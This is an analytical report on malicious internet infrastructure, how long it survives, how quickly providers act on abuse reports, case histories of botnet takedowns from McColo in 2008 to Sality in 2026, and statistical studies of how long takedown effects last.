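Cloud companies rent out functions that run for a few seconds and sandboxes (temporary isolated computers for running code). They also rent out tunnels, which give a hidden machine a public address at a reputable company. A script can create any of these and discard it minutes later. *Plug. Play. Persist. Inside a Ready-to-Go Havoc C2 Infrastructure* (2025) describes a single Microsoft cloud address that hosted malware, a fake Google account-recovery page and a C2 server. Many organisations couldn't block Microsoft's addresses without losing services they rely on, and the attacker can delete everything before investigators finish gathering evidence.

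The attacker does need a cloud account, though. The provider can close it along with everything running under it, and can search for other accounts with the same payment card. A firm can also limit which cloud services each of its machines may contact.

Attackers don't always change infrastructure as quickly as they could. They have no reason to move a file, for example, if nobody removes it. Over 13 months, *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked PDF files that lead readers to malicious sites, and found that those in cloud file storage stayed online for an average of six months.

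Command and control can also run through ordinary public services. The attacker leaves instructions in a shared document, a chat channel or a social media post, and the malware reads them over an encrypted connection to a service that the victim's staff may also use daily. Sometimes the post contains only the address of the real server, and the attacker updates it after a takedown. The service's operator can delete the post and may be able to identify the machines that were reading it from its logs. The attacker can replace a deleted account in minutes, but the malware has to know where to find the new one. A firm that can't block the service can still check for machines that have little reason to use it, such as a payroll server reading a chat channel.

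Attackers can store a server's address on a public blockchain, a ledger that thousands of computers copy, where nobody can delete it. The attacker pays a small fee to record the address in a transaction, and the malware looks it up. After a takedown he records a new address, as the operators of the Glupteba botnet did on the Bitcoin blockchain. Defenders can also read each new address as soon as it appears and ask the hosting company to remove the server. Malware rarely carries its own copy of the ledger, so it usually reads the record through a public gateway that a firm can block. The attacker has to keep the secret key that authorises his transactions, and he can't easily replace it without updating the malware.

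### Why blocking a shared provider harms legitimate users

*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that first appeared between January and May 2026 on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and websites with many security products. At least five products had flagged each domain. Two IP addresses belonging to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, each handled traffic for more than 230,000 attack domains. A firm that blocked either address would block all the attack domains behind it, along with any legitimate sites that share it. The servers behind Cloudflare would keep running, and their operators could move to another relay.

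Defenders disagree about how much to target whole networks. eco's *topDNS Report Monthly Analysis for ISPs June 2026* (2026), from a German internet industry association, counted 752,518 malicious web addresses in the top 50 networks in May 2026 and argues for measures aimed at those networks. CISA's guide warns that blocking an entire network may stop legitimate traffic and miss criminals who have spread their servers across several. The two positions are compatible if the measures consist of getting network operators to remove bad customers. However, a count of malicious addresses is a misleading guide to what to block, because it puts the largest networks at the top. Cloudflare and Amazon both rank in the top three in Mashood and Nabeel's data, but a small network with 1,000 malicious sites and nothing else would be far safer to block.

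Suspending a domain can cause the same kind of harm. About 11% of the domains in that data were probably legitimate ones that attackers had broken into, judging by their age or popularity. Suspending one of these would take the owner's website offline, and probably their email too. To avoid this, a registrar has to find out who is responsible first, which takes time.

### How long malicious infrastructure lasts

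Published lifetimes range from about an hour to several months, largely because researchers measure between different start and end points. Mashood and Nabeel measured the time from registration to first detection and found a median of 60 days for attacker-created domains. About 7% were detected within a day and 30% within a week, while 10% took more than 403 days. These figures overstate how long victims were at risk, because an attacker may register a domain and leave it unused for weeks.

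The timing of victims' visits gives a better idea of the danger. *Sunrise to Sunset*, a 2020 study, found that in an average phishing attack, 21 hours passed between the first and last victims' visits. The attack was detected nine hours after the first visit, when more than 40% of that time had passed.

Two studies report very different average times from detection to removal. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, which used data from 2021 to 2024, found that phishing domains took 11.5 days to disappear from the registry's records. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) found a time of about an hour for domains that appeared on blocklists between August 2023 and January 2024.

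Part of the explanation is that Nosyk and colleagues counted only domains that disappeared within a month. Suppose 90 out of 100 domains disappear after an hour and the other 10 last 100 days. The average lifetime is about 10 days across all 100 domains, but one hour if those that lasted more than a month are left out. The one-hour figure shows how quickly registrars can act when they do act. Estimating how many malicious domains are active with N = rT requires the longer average.

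In a letter to ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, Rose and Aaron (2026) report that 16.8 million domains, 20% of all those created in the year they studied, ended up on blocklists. This is about 46,000 a day. If each stayed up for 11.5 days after detection, about 530,000 domains that defenders already knew about would be active at any moment. This estimate is rough because the 11.5-day figure comes from phishing domains in earlier years.

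Many servers that have nothing to do with crime are also short-lived. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked servers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models, whose owners had left them open to the internet. Of 152,137 addresses seen over about a year, 26% appeared on only one day, and the median survival was five days. *Exposed by Design* (2026) looked at servers that connect AI agents to outside tools. Of 464 running on 21 July 2026, 42% were unreachable three days later, most of them probably because developers had finished a test or closed a laptop. A rule that treated every short-lived server as malicious would flag many harmless ones like these.

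### How long providers take to act on a report

*ReDence* (2026), the most recent field test, describes an AI system that investigates suspected scam websites. The researchers ran it on newly active domains from 1 to 28 October 2026, confirmed 4,042 scam sites by hand, and reported each one immediately. At first 17.7% of the sites were unavailable, rising to 41.3% after seven days, so most were still online a week after being reported. Some of the increase may have had other causes, such as operators taking down their own sites or complaints from other people.

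The sites used 71 providers. Of these, 27 never replied and 18 only acknowledged the report. The other 26 confirmed that the reports had helped them take down 583 sites, about one in seven. Some companies said the system's evidence had saved them time because their analysts could check each finding themselves.

How quickly a site went down depended heavily on the type of scam. Within a week, 81% of sites posing as banks or card companies were unavailable, and those that went down did so after a median of 40 hours. For fake home-improvement businesses, the figures were 22% and 154 hours. In an earlier trial, the system took a median of 44 seconds to investigate a website. Automation has therefore made investigation very fast, but the decision to remove a site still takes days and is sometimes never made.

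Figures from the domain industry are somewhat better. NiceNIC (2026), a registrar, reports that in April 2026 it suspended 79% of the 10,314 domains it received complaints about, with an average response time of 2.0 days. It later restored 350 of them. In March it received 20% more complaints but responded in an average of 1.7 days, so workload alone doesn't explain the delay. The DNS Research Federation (DNSRF) found that registries and registrars together dealt with fewer than 80% of reports within 24 hours.

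Extra abuse reports don't always speed up takedowns. Nosyk and colleagues reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars, and these domains lasted 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for domains they hadn't reported. The registrars may already have been following the same blocklists, in which case they learned nothing new from the reports.

In the same study, Nosyk and colleagues compared registrars' prices and practices with the number of phishing domains at each. They found almost no relationship between removal time and abuse, which suggests that faster removal does little to drive attackers away from a registrar. Price and convenience were much more strongly associated with abuse. Each dollar of discount was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and registrars that let software register domains or open accounts automatically had about five times as many. Registrars that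 checked a customer's email address or phone number before the purchase had 70% fewer. These are correlations, and attackers turned away by one registrar may simply go to another. Still, they fit the cost model, in which making each replacement domain more expensive can achieve more than removing domains sooner.

### What outside observers can't see

All of these measurements leave out infrastructure that nobody has noticed. *BotScan* (2026) gives some idea of how much there may be. It looked for the C2 servers behind botnets of internet-connected devices by imitating the messages that infected devices send. It probed the same groups of addresses every two days for 20 days and found 514 active C2 servers that an earlier scan had missed. Many answered only some of the probes, and new ones were still turning up on the last day.

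Attackers' longest-lived servers may also be the ones that escape notice. *Characterizing Large-Scale Adversarial Activities Through Large-Scale Honey-Nets* (2025) recorded attacks on decoy machines and found that some source addresses disappeared quickly while others persisted. The paper attributes this to attackers combining disposable machines with stable ones. If so, studies that rely on blocklists capture mostly the disposable machines and make the whole operation look shorter-lived than it is.

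Even when a known site disappears, an observer often can't tell why. Bunton (2026) of the NetBeacon Institute, which collects reports of domain abuse, gives examples in slides for a June ICANN meeting. An error message may mean that the host has suspended the account or that the site blocks visitors from the observer's country. If a domain's name servers have changed, either the registrar or the attacker could have changed them. A count of successful takedowns can therefore include sites that the attacker abandoned or moved.

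It is harder still to tell whether a person, a script or an AI agent made a replacement. Mashood and Nabeel found 2,168 attack domains registered through one company on one day. Many such groups contain names like 10jfr.top and 10jgr.top, which look machine-generated, but a simple script could have produced them. Fast replacement doesn't prove that an AI agent was involved either, since fast flux needs no AI.

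An outsider watching the botnet in TrendAI's logs would have seen infected machines move to a new control server, but only the record of the criminal's session with an agent revealed that the agent had set up the server on his orders. To find out who or what decides to rebuild, investigators need similar records from the attacker's machines, the cloud accounts he used or the company that provides the AI model.

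## Case histories of botnet takedowns, 2008 to 2026

Outsiders can measure how long an attacker takes to rebuild after a takedown because they know exactly when the attacker lost the infrastructure. Some operators have returned within a day and others have taken most of a year, depending partly on what the defenders left intact.

### Early takedowns

In November 2008, two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company whose customers ran several of the world's largest spam botnets. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost immediately. But the infected computers still had the malware, and one botnet, Srizbi, could generate spare domain names for its control servers. Researchers registered these names before the operators could, but stopped after a while because of the cost. The operators then registered the next ones, and Srizbi was sending spam again about two weeks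 after the shutdown. When McColo briefly found a new provider, the operators of another botnet, Rustock, used a few hours of connection to direct their machines to servers elsewhere.

In March 2010, providers cut off Troyak, a network that connected several hosts of the Zeus banking malware to the internet. About a quarter of the known Zeus control servers went offline, but Troyak found other providers within days.

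Defenders twice took complete control of the peer-to-peer botnet Kelihos, but its operator built another. Microsoft and the security company Kaspersky took over the first version, which had infected an estimated 40,000 computers, in September 2011. A second version, Kelihos.B, used a slightly different protocol. In March 2012, CrowdStrike and other security companies inserted fake entries into its network. According to Sophos, these spread until they had replaced the peer list on every infected machine. All the machines then contacted the defenders' sinkhole. A third version of Kelihos was spreading within a day because the operator could still infect new computers.

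CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* identifies the operator of Kelihos as Pyotr Levashov, who had also run its predecessors, Storm and Waledac. Kelihos kept operating until April 2017, when Spanish police arrested Levashov while defenders took over the botnet.

In December 2013, Microsoft and several police agencies acted against ZeroAccess, a botnet that earned money by faking clicks on advertisements. They blocked the servers that ran the fraud but left the peer-to-peer network alone, even though Rossow and colleagues had found it one of the easier peer-to-peer botnets to sinkhole. Within a day, the operators sent new instructions over that network. When investigators tracked down the replacement servers, the operators sent an update containing the words "WHITE FLAG" and stopped. They resumed the fraud three months later.

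### Gameover Zeus, 2014

Gameover Zeus was harder to take down because it had recovery channels. In June 2014, an international operation led by the FBI attacked those channels and the peer-to-peer network together.

Researchers worked out the domain-generation algorithm and listed the domains that infected machines would try in future, 52,000 for a single year. Defenders then sinkholed those domains and spread a false peer list through the botnet. According to CrowdStrike, which took part, the list stopped the operators from adding new peers and gradually isolated the infected machines. Other teams disrupted the back-end servers at the same time, so that the operators couldn't retake the botnet during the first few hours, while the false list was still spreading.

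The malware stayed on the infected computers, which the FBI estimated to number between 500,000 and a million. A month later, the US Justice Department reported that the number had fallen by about 31% as owners cleaned their machines. Prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian they accused of running the botnet, but nobody arrested him.

About five weeks after the takedown, criminals began distributing a new variant that used generated domains instead of a peer-to-peer network. Unlike the operators of Srizbi, these criminals had to infect new computers, because the sinkhole still controlled the old ones. The new botnet stayed far smaller than the original.

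### TrickBot and Emotet, 2020 and 2021

TrickBot started as banking malware and became one of the main ways for ransomware gangs to get into companies. In September 2020, US Cyber Command reportedly sent infected machines a settings file with a useless server address. The following month, Microsoft obtained a court order and worked with hosting companies and internet providers in several countries to disable the control servers.

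Microsoft reported that it had disabled 62 of the 69 TrickBot servers it first identified. The operators brought 59 new ones into use, and Microsoft and its partners disabled 58 of those. Within about a week, they had removed 120 of 128 servers, or 94%. But TrickBot was infecting computers again within weeks. The operators still had a few servers and a fallback in a decentralised domain system that no registrar controls, and they could buy infections from other gangs.

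One of Microsoft's aims was to protect the US election that November from ransomware, so even a short interruption was useful. But the interruption didn't eliminate TrickBot. Fortune (2024) listed the malware among the targets of a large police operation in May 2024, and *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) listed it as a target again a year later.

Emotet infected computers through email and then installed other criminals' malware on them. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers from the inside and redirected infected machines to their own servers. Police in Ukraine arrested two people accused of maintaining the infrastructure and seized cash and gold. Dutch investigators found a database of stolen email addresses and passwords, and set up a website where people could check whether theirs were in it. Eurojust's *World's most dangerous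 malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* describes how emergency response teams around the world received information so they could notify victims and start cleaning their systems.

The police also sent infected machines an update that removed Emotet on 25 April 2021, so the operators couldn't regain the old botnet even if they recovered its servers.

Emotet returned in November, ten months after the takedown. TrickBot installed the first new copies on computers it already controlled, as Emotet had previously done for TrickBot. Police had removed every recovery channel that Emotet's operators ran themselves, but the operators could still rebuild through another gang's botnet.

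### Operation Endgame and the return of StealC

Since 2024, European and North American police have responded to such returns with repeated takedowns, known as Operation Endgame. The first round, in May 2024, led to four arrests. Investigators also obtained a database of people who had paid to install malware through the Smokeloader botnet, and later used it to find and question them. The targets of the second round, in May 2025, included groups that had re-emerged after the first. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* reports that DanaBot, one of the second round's targets, returned six months later with new servers and cryptocurrency wallets.

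In June 2026 Operation Endgame turned to SocGholish, Amadey and StealC, which other criminals used to break into computers or steal data from them. Over five days, authorities neutralised 326 servers and 142 domains and recovered 27 million sets of stolen data, according to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

SocGholish spreads through hacked WordPress sites, which show visitors a fake browser update. Dutch police removed backdoors and malware from 14,971 of these sites. But investigators had also found leaked login details for 1.4 million websites, which the operators could use to regain some of SocGholish's reach unless the site owners changed their passwords. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* links SocGholish to Evil Corp, a Russian group to which it also attributes earlier Zeus malware.

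The headline of the same announcement describes more than €41 million in cryptocurrency as "seized", but according to the text, investigators only identified and flagged the money, which restricted its use. Flagging makes it harder for the owners to sell the currency through an exchange that checks where deposits come from.

Amadey installs other malware, and StealC copies passwords and login cookies from infected computers. Different criminals developed them, but Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026) reports that AI-assisted analysis revealed that they shared infrastructure. The company's lawyers could then pursue both in a single case as parts of one conspiracy.

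Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) describes in more detail how investigators used AI. They built an agent to analyse what each function in the malware did, and prompted a model to write a script that decrypted hidden text and extracted the malware's settings. They also used Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to find server addresses in the code, and then to help write software that confirmed which servers were active. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, says work that would have taken hours or days took minutes.

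That speeds up the investigation, but Microsoft still needed court orders and providers' cooperation to shut down more than 200 malicious domains and IP addresses. It also cut off over 18,000 infected computers, only about an eighth of the 140,000 it had linked to the two tools in the first half of May, though many of the others may no longer have been running the malware.

StealC is designed so that its customers don't need to keep control of a computer. It sends the data it finds to its server and can then delete itself. If it can't register with the server, it stops immediately. A takedown protects people whose computers have just received an old copy, but it does nothing about passwords already stolen. The seller has no large botnet to recover. He needs new servers, and his customers need new copies of the program with the new addresses.

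Ahmed (2026) reported in *StealC Malware Returns as Stadia RAT After Operation Endgame Takedown* that by October the seller was offering a successor that reused old code and combined password theft with remote control of the victim's computer. StealC's own servers were also back, and police dismantled 102 of them in November, according to Otto (2026) in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. German investigators had traced the servers to Virtualine, a bulletproof hosting company that the FBI seized in October.

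StealC's operators had rebuilt a network of this size in less than five months. The November action produced no arrests, charges or cryptocurrency seizures, according to *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026), so little prevents the operators from building a third network.

### NetNut and Popa, July 2026

NetNut's residential proxy network ran on more than two million devices, often without their owners' knowledge. Cheap Android televisions, streaming boxes and unofficial apps contained its software, which researchers call the Popa botnet. Google counted 316 groups of attackers using NetNut in one week in June.

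In early July, the FBI seized hundreds of domains, while Google disabled the accounts that NetNut had used for command and control. Google also changed Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, so that it warned users and disabled apps containing the software. The change reached devices without police having to contact each owner. But Play Protect comes only with devices that Google has certified, and off-brand boxes often aren't certified.

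Google says that the action reduced the number of devices available to NetNut "by millions". This figure, which Google reports for its own operation, would be most or all of the network. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the FBI's banner appeared on netnut.com while NetNut's main commercial site, netnut.io, was still online. Some security experts replied that the control servers mattered more than the domains, and that the second domain might take longer to seize because it involved another registrar and jurisdiction.

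NetNut also differed from the other targets because it had links to a legal business. Several investigations connected it to Alarum Technologies, an Israeli company listed on Nasdaq, which promised to cooperate with the police. A listed company answers to shareholders, so it can't restart under a new name as quickly as a gang can. But NetNut let resellers offer its network under their own brands, so customers who had lost access might not have known that their next supplier used the same devices.

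### Sality, August 2026

Sality, which Rossow and colleagues had found very resistant to sinkholing, had been running since 2003.

Every 40 minutes, a machine infected with Sality checks whether the machines on its contact list are online. It raises the reputation of those that answer and removes those that repeatedly fail to answer. On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners used this routine to make infected machines discard their genuine contacts, then filled the empty places with sinkholes. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that Sality accepts any machine that uses its protocol correctly, without checking who owns it. The defenders started with the publicly reachable machines that passed messages around the network. Most of the others were behind home routers or firewalls, so the defenders had to wait for them to make contact.

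The operator couldn't fix this weakness by releasing a better version. Sality spreads by attaching itself to program files, so a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, splitting the botnet in two. Most modern malware can update itself, and an AI agent could write the update, so defenders won't often have this advantage.

Infected machines could also download malware from web addresses they had already received. Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania therefore acted against Sality's domains during the same operation.

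The Sality takedown cut off more than 15,000 machines from the botnet's operator. CrowdStrike warned that malware already installed on them remained active, including a tool that replaces a copied cryptocurrency address with the operator's own. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* describes how the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks infected computers, began working with internet providers to find the machines' owners.

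Reports of Sality's size varied widely. In *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, Kapko (2026) wrote that it had infected more than 11 million devices. Europol's figure, in The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), was 11 million IP addresses over the botnet's lifetime, which overstates the number of machines. Europol put the peak at up to a million machines. By the time defenders removed Sality, it had shrunk by more than 98% from that peak.

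Kapko also reported CrowdStrike's claim that the botnet was irrecoverable. That may well be true of the old network, but the operator remained free. Martin (2026) noted on 2 September, in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, that the operator might still build a replacement.

### What the operations had in common

| Operation | Every recovery channel removed at once? | Infected machines cleaned? | Arrests | Money seized | Return |
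|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, 2008 | No | No | None | None | Srizbi in about two weeks |
| Troyak, 2010 | No | No | None | None | Within days |
| Kelihos.B, 2012 | Yes, for the existing network | No | None until 2017 | None | New version within a day |
| ZeroAccess, 2013 | No | No | None | None | New instructions within a day; fraud resumed after three months |
| Gameover Zeus, 2014 | Yes | Partly, by owners | None | None | Small variant after five weeks |
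| TrickBot, 2020 | No | No | None at the time | None | Within weeks |
| Emotet, 2021 | All except another gang's botnet | Yes, by a police update | Two | Some cash and gold | After ten months |
| SocGholish, Amadey and StealC, June 2026 | No, for StealC | Nearly 15,000 websites | None announced | €41 million restricted, not seized | StealC servers back by November |
| NetNut, July 2026 | No, the main site stayed up at first | Partly, through Play Protect | None reported | None reported | Main site never fully went down at first |
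| Sality, August 2026 | Yes, for the existing network | No, but owners are being told | None | None reported | Operator free to try |

Removing all of a botnet's control channels at once seems to keep its operators from regaining the machines they had already infected. The operators of Kelihos and Gameover Zeus had to infect new machines, whereas Srizbi's operators recovered theirs with a handful of domain names. Removing every channel doesn't stop operators who can easily infect new machines, as Kelihos's operators did within a day.

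Arrests appear to matter most when they reach the person in charge. Levashov built one botnet after another until his arrest, while Emotet survived the arrest of two people who maintained its servers. None of the older operations took enough money to test whether losing it keeps operators from returning. Restricting €41 million in June 2026 didn't prevent StealC's return, but the announcement doesn't show how much of that money belonged to StealC's operators.

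Ten cases are too few to support firm conclusions, particularly as they are among the best known. Microsoft alone has filed around 40 cases since 2008, and its *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists major ones that the company chose itself. Relying on well-known cases may also make takedowns look less effective than they are, because botnets are more likely to make the news if they come back.

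Nearly all the figures come from the takedowns' organisers, who count what they removed on the day and seldom publish what was running three months later. Microsoft's count of TrickBot's replacement servers is an exception. Even with better figures, it would be hard to tell which measure worked. Police took over Emotet's servers, arrested two people and cleaned the infected machines, all within three months, so Emotet's long absence could be due to any of these. Statistical studies that compare many attacks before and after a takedown can separate some of the causes.

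### Do takedowns make attackers stronger?

Critics argue that takedowns train operators to build better botnets, and some evidence supports this. Criminals developed the peer-to-peer version of Zeus, with generated domains, after providers and police had spent years disconnecting ordinary Zeus servers. When Emotet returned, it encrypted its traffic differently. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a botnet designed to resist takedown, with four separate control channels. One kept server addresses on a public blockchain, and another used the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An operator who has seen others lose a single server has good reason to prepare like this.

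But operators also improve their malware to get past antivirus software and win customers from their rivals, so some of these changes might have come anyway. Operators also don't always return stronger after a takedown. The Gameover Zeus variant dropped the peer-to-peer network that had been the original's main defence. Sality's operator never managed to repair his botnet, although he had more than twenty years to watch others being taken down.

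Even a brief disruption costs operators money, because they lose sales while the servers are down and have to pay for new ones. They may also lose their customers' trust, which is harder to replace. Customers have to believe that the botnet will still work next week and that the seller won't let the police get their details. Smokeloader's customers found out that their names were in a seized database only when investigators came to question them. Rebuilding also exposes operators to further investigation. Carsten Meywirth, head of cybercrime at Germany's federal police, said after the second StealC action that anyone who rebuilds "leaves new leads that we will pursue".

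But customers who leave one seller often go to another. Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks* quotes Shadowserver's finding that Rhadamanthys, another password stealer, became a leading one after police disrupted the market in May 2025. Police took down Rhadamanthys that November as well. In such a market, a takedown can ruin one seller without making victims much safer, unless police hit several sellers at once or follow the customers to the next one.

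AI agents could weaken the argument that takedowns impose costs on operators. The criminal in TrendAI's logs gave his agent notes, and notes like these preserve what an operator learned from the last takedown and make the next rebuild cheaper. But they can't restore the value of cryptocurrency that exchanges refuse to accept, or customers' trust in a seller whose database the police have copied.

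## Before-and-after measurements of takedowns

To estimate how many attacks a takedown prevented before the botnet came back, researchers measure activity before and after the takedown and work out what it would have been without one. A case history can show that the botnet came back, but it can't provide this estimate.

### Estimating what would have happened anyway

The weekly attack counts below are invented. In two of the three series, police carry out a takedown at the start of week 4.

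| Week | Steady decline, with takedown | Last winter, no takedown | This winter, with takedown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 700 | 700 | 560 |
| 5 | 600 | 700 | 560 |
| 6 | 500 | 700 | 560 |
| 7 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A steady decline in attacks can make an ineffective takedown look successful. If attacks fall by 100 a week both before and after the takedown, they could average 900 a week in the three weeks before it and 600 in the three weeks after, even though the takedown made no difference.

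Attacks fell by 44% after this winter's takedown, from 1,000 to 560. But they also fell to 700 over last winter's holidays, when there was no takedown. Measured against that holiday level, the takedown reduced attacks by only 20%. The holidays also make the criminals' recovery look more sudden than it was. Attacks rose by 440 in week 7, but 300 of that was the usual rise when the holidays end.

Interrupted time-series analysis tries to correct for both problems by fitting a statistical model to a long run of counts. The model includes the trend, the time of year and a term for the weeks in which the takedown may have had an effect. That term measures how far the counts in those weeks differ from what the trend and season predict. The result can still be misleading if something else changed at the same time.

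Researchers can also compare the target with similar operations that police left alone. SpyCloud's *Peers Held, StealC Didn't* does this for the June 2026 action against the password stealer StealC. StealC declined while its rivals held steady, so a general fall in crime is unlikely to explain the decline. But if some of StealC's customers moved to those rivals, the comparison overstates the benefit to victims.

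### How long attacks stayed down

Websites called booters sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month, and some customers are teenagers who disrupt online exams or disconnect opponents from games. On 14 December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023, the authorities seized another 13 domains from 11 booters, nine of which had already lost domains in December.

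*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the results with four sources of attack data covering July 2021 to June 2023. Two networks of decoy servers, HOPSCOTCH and AmpPot, recorded attacks that bounce traffic off misconfigured machines using UDP, an internet protocol that booters commonly exploit. The network security company NETSCOUT supplied alerts from its customers, covering attacks that use UDP or another protocol, TCP. The researchers also visited 207 booters' websites every Monday to record the attack totals they advertised.

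The table gives the changes implied by their models. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes, which chance alone would rarely produce.

| Source | After the December 2022 seizures | Christmas 2021, with no seizures |
|---|---|---|
| HOPSCOTCH (UDP) | −39%* | −37%* |
| AmpPot (UDP) | −43%* | +24% |
| NETSCOUT (UDP) | −16%* | −18%* |
| NETSCOUT (TCP) | −1% | −20%* |
| Booters' own totals | −13%* | −9% |

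Vu and colleagues put the overall reduction after the December seizures at 20–40%. It lasted at most about six weeks. The May seizures had no statistically significant effect in any of the sources.

Even the December effect is less certain than it looks. In HOPSCOTCH, NETSCOUT's UDP alerts and the booters' own totals, attacks fell about as much at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, as they did in 2022. Only AmpPot shows a clear difference between the two winters. Vu and colleagues still think the takedown contributed, because the 2022 drop was significant in all four sources and the 2021 drop in only two. They treat their estimate as an upper limit that may include the effects of other causes. The six-week duration is also approximate, because they chose it partly by testing which period fitted the data best.

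An older study of spam also produced a figure of six weeks. Edwards (2016), in *Evidence-based Cybersecurity*, used ten years of records from a spam trap that had collected 127 billion messages. A spam trap is a domain whose email addresses nobody has ever published or used, so any message it receives is spam. For each of 260 internet providers in 60 countries, Edwards divided the number of addresses sending spam each week by the provider's number of customers. He modeled this rate mainly from the previous week's rate and estimated how much it shifted after each of 11 takedowns and one voluntary closure.

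| Event | Method | Change in first week | Change after six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Communications cut | −17.4% | +44.6% |
| Mariposa, December 2009 | Control servers taken over | +35.8% | +34.8% |
| Waledac, March 2010 | Communications cut | Not significant | −3.5% |
| Spamit.com, October 2010 | Closed by its operators | Not significant | +6.1% |
| Bredolab, October 2010 | Servers seized, arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% |
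| Rustock, March 2011 | Servers seized | −20.2% | −13.9% |
| Coreflood, April 2011 | Communications cut | −7.3% | +13.8% |
| Kelihos, September 2011 | Communications cut | +6.4% | +31.6% |
| Kelihos.B, March 2012 | Communications cut | Not significant | +30.1% |
| Hermes-Carberp, June 2012 | Arrests | +21.4% | +9.0% |
| Grum, July 2012 | Communications cut | −11.3% | +49.4% |
| Virut, January 2013 | Communications cut | −21.7% | +113.8% |

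The rate fell in the first week after six of the 12 events, but after six weeks it was lower in only three cases. Beyond six weeks, Edwards found no further significant changes that he could attribute to a takedown. Most of the takedowns had no benefit left by then, and some had never had one, though later work often cites the study as evidence that the effects of takedowns fade within six weeks. The result also agrees less closely with the booter study than the matching number suggests, because six weeks is how long Edwards could trace any effect, good or bad, whereas for booters it is how long attacks took to recover.

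The large increases don't prove that takedowns cause spam. Spam rates were extremely volatile, and one provider in Pakistan had an 800-fold rise in a single week. Some takedowns came so close together that the model couldn't separate their effects. The data came from a single trap, which may have caught spam from only some gangs.

### Where the activity went

Of the 48 booters that lost domains in December 2022, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters that lost domains the following May came back, after a median of 42 hours. Yet the median time from registering a new domain to having a working site fell from 8 hours to 2, so most of the delay in May came before operators registered a new domain. Some operators keep spare domains ready, while others wait a few days to see what the police do next.

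The sites that returned after December drew 80–90% fewer visits than the originals, even though most had nearly identical names. The number of attacks still recovered, because many small new booters launched enough to replace those lost. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both rounds of seizures but grew no faster than before. After a similar takedown in 2018, by contrast, the big booters had absorbed the market.

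Edwards found signs that botnets moved between countries after takedowns. Six weeks after the Bredolab takedown, the spam rate had fallen worldwide but nearly doubled in the Czech Republic. After the Grum takedown, it fell in South America and rose in most other regions. Botnets may have moved to places with more vulnerable computers, but Edwards measured total spam and couldn't track individual botnets.

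In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) tracked individual operations using download records from 12 million customers of the security company Symantec, sampled one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. During that year, police acted against three networks that delivered malware to new victims.

Dridex, which steals banking details, grew throughout a sinkhole operation that lasted about 60 days. It kept growing until the end of February 2016, using servers in up to 35 countries. The sinkhole may have covered only the servers that controlled infected machines, leaving the ones that infected new machines untouched. Ife and colleagues also suggest defiance, a term from criminology for responding to a crackdown by committing more crime. Dridex started using more servers in the United States and Britain, the countries leading the operation, but its operators may only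 have been replacing servers they had lost there. Activity declined from March for unknown reasons. Anyone who had measured it only before the takedown and at the end of the year could have attributed the decline to the police.

Dorkbot's activity dipped briefly after police seized servers in December 2015, then continued. The botnet was already switching its main server between countries, and it replaced almost all of its files every week. Its activity was so erratic that the dip may have been a coincidence.

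Upatre was malware that mainly installed Dyre, a program that steals banking details. Upatre's activity fell sharply for several weeks around and after the arrest of Dyre's operators in Moscow in November 2015. The following April, it stopped relying on email services and began using a file-hosting site and Russian domains, most of which an algorithm had probably generated. Ife and colleagues had no details of what police had removed and no estimate of what would have happened without the police action, so they could describe these changes but not establish their causes.

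### Infrastructure that takedowns missed

Some takedowns have little effect because defenders don't know about the whole network. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) introduced rza, a system that searches for the parts defenders have missed. It looks up the attacker's known domains in a passive DNS database, which records the addresses that domain names pointed to on past dates. This reveals other domains that recently used the same servers. After removing popular websites, rza marks the domains that known malware contacts and those with a bad reputation.

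It then runs the malware twice without access to its control servers, once for a set time and once for twice as long. If the malware tries a few extra addresses, and no more when run for longer, it probably has a fixed list of spares. If it tries many more when run for longer, it is probably generating domain names or searching for other infected machines.

The recommended takedown depends on the result. If the malware has no fallback, removing its domains is enough. If it has a fixed list of spare domains, rza adds them and repeats the search. If it generates domain names or uses a peer-to-peer network, defenders need extra steps like those taken against Gameover Zeus.

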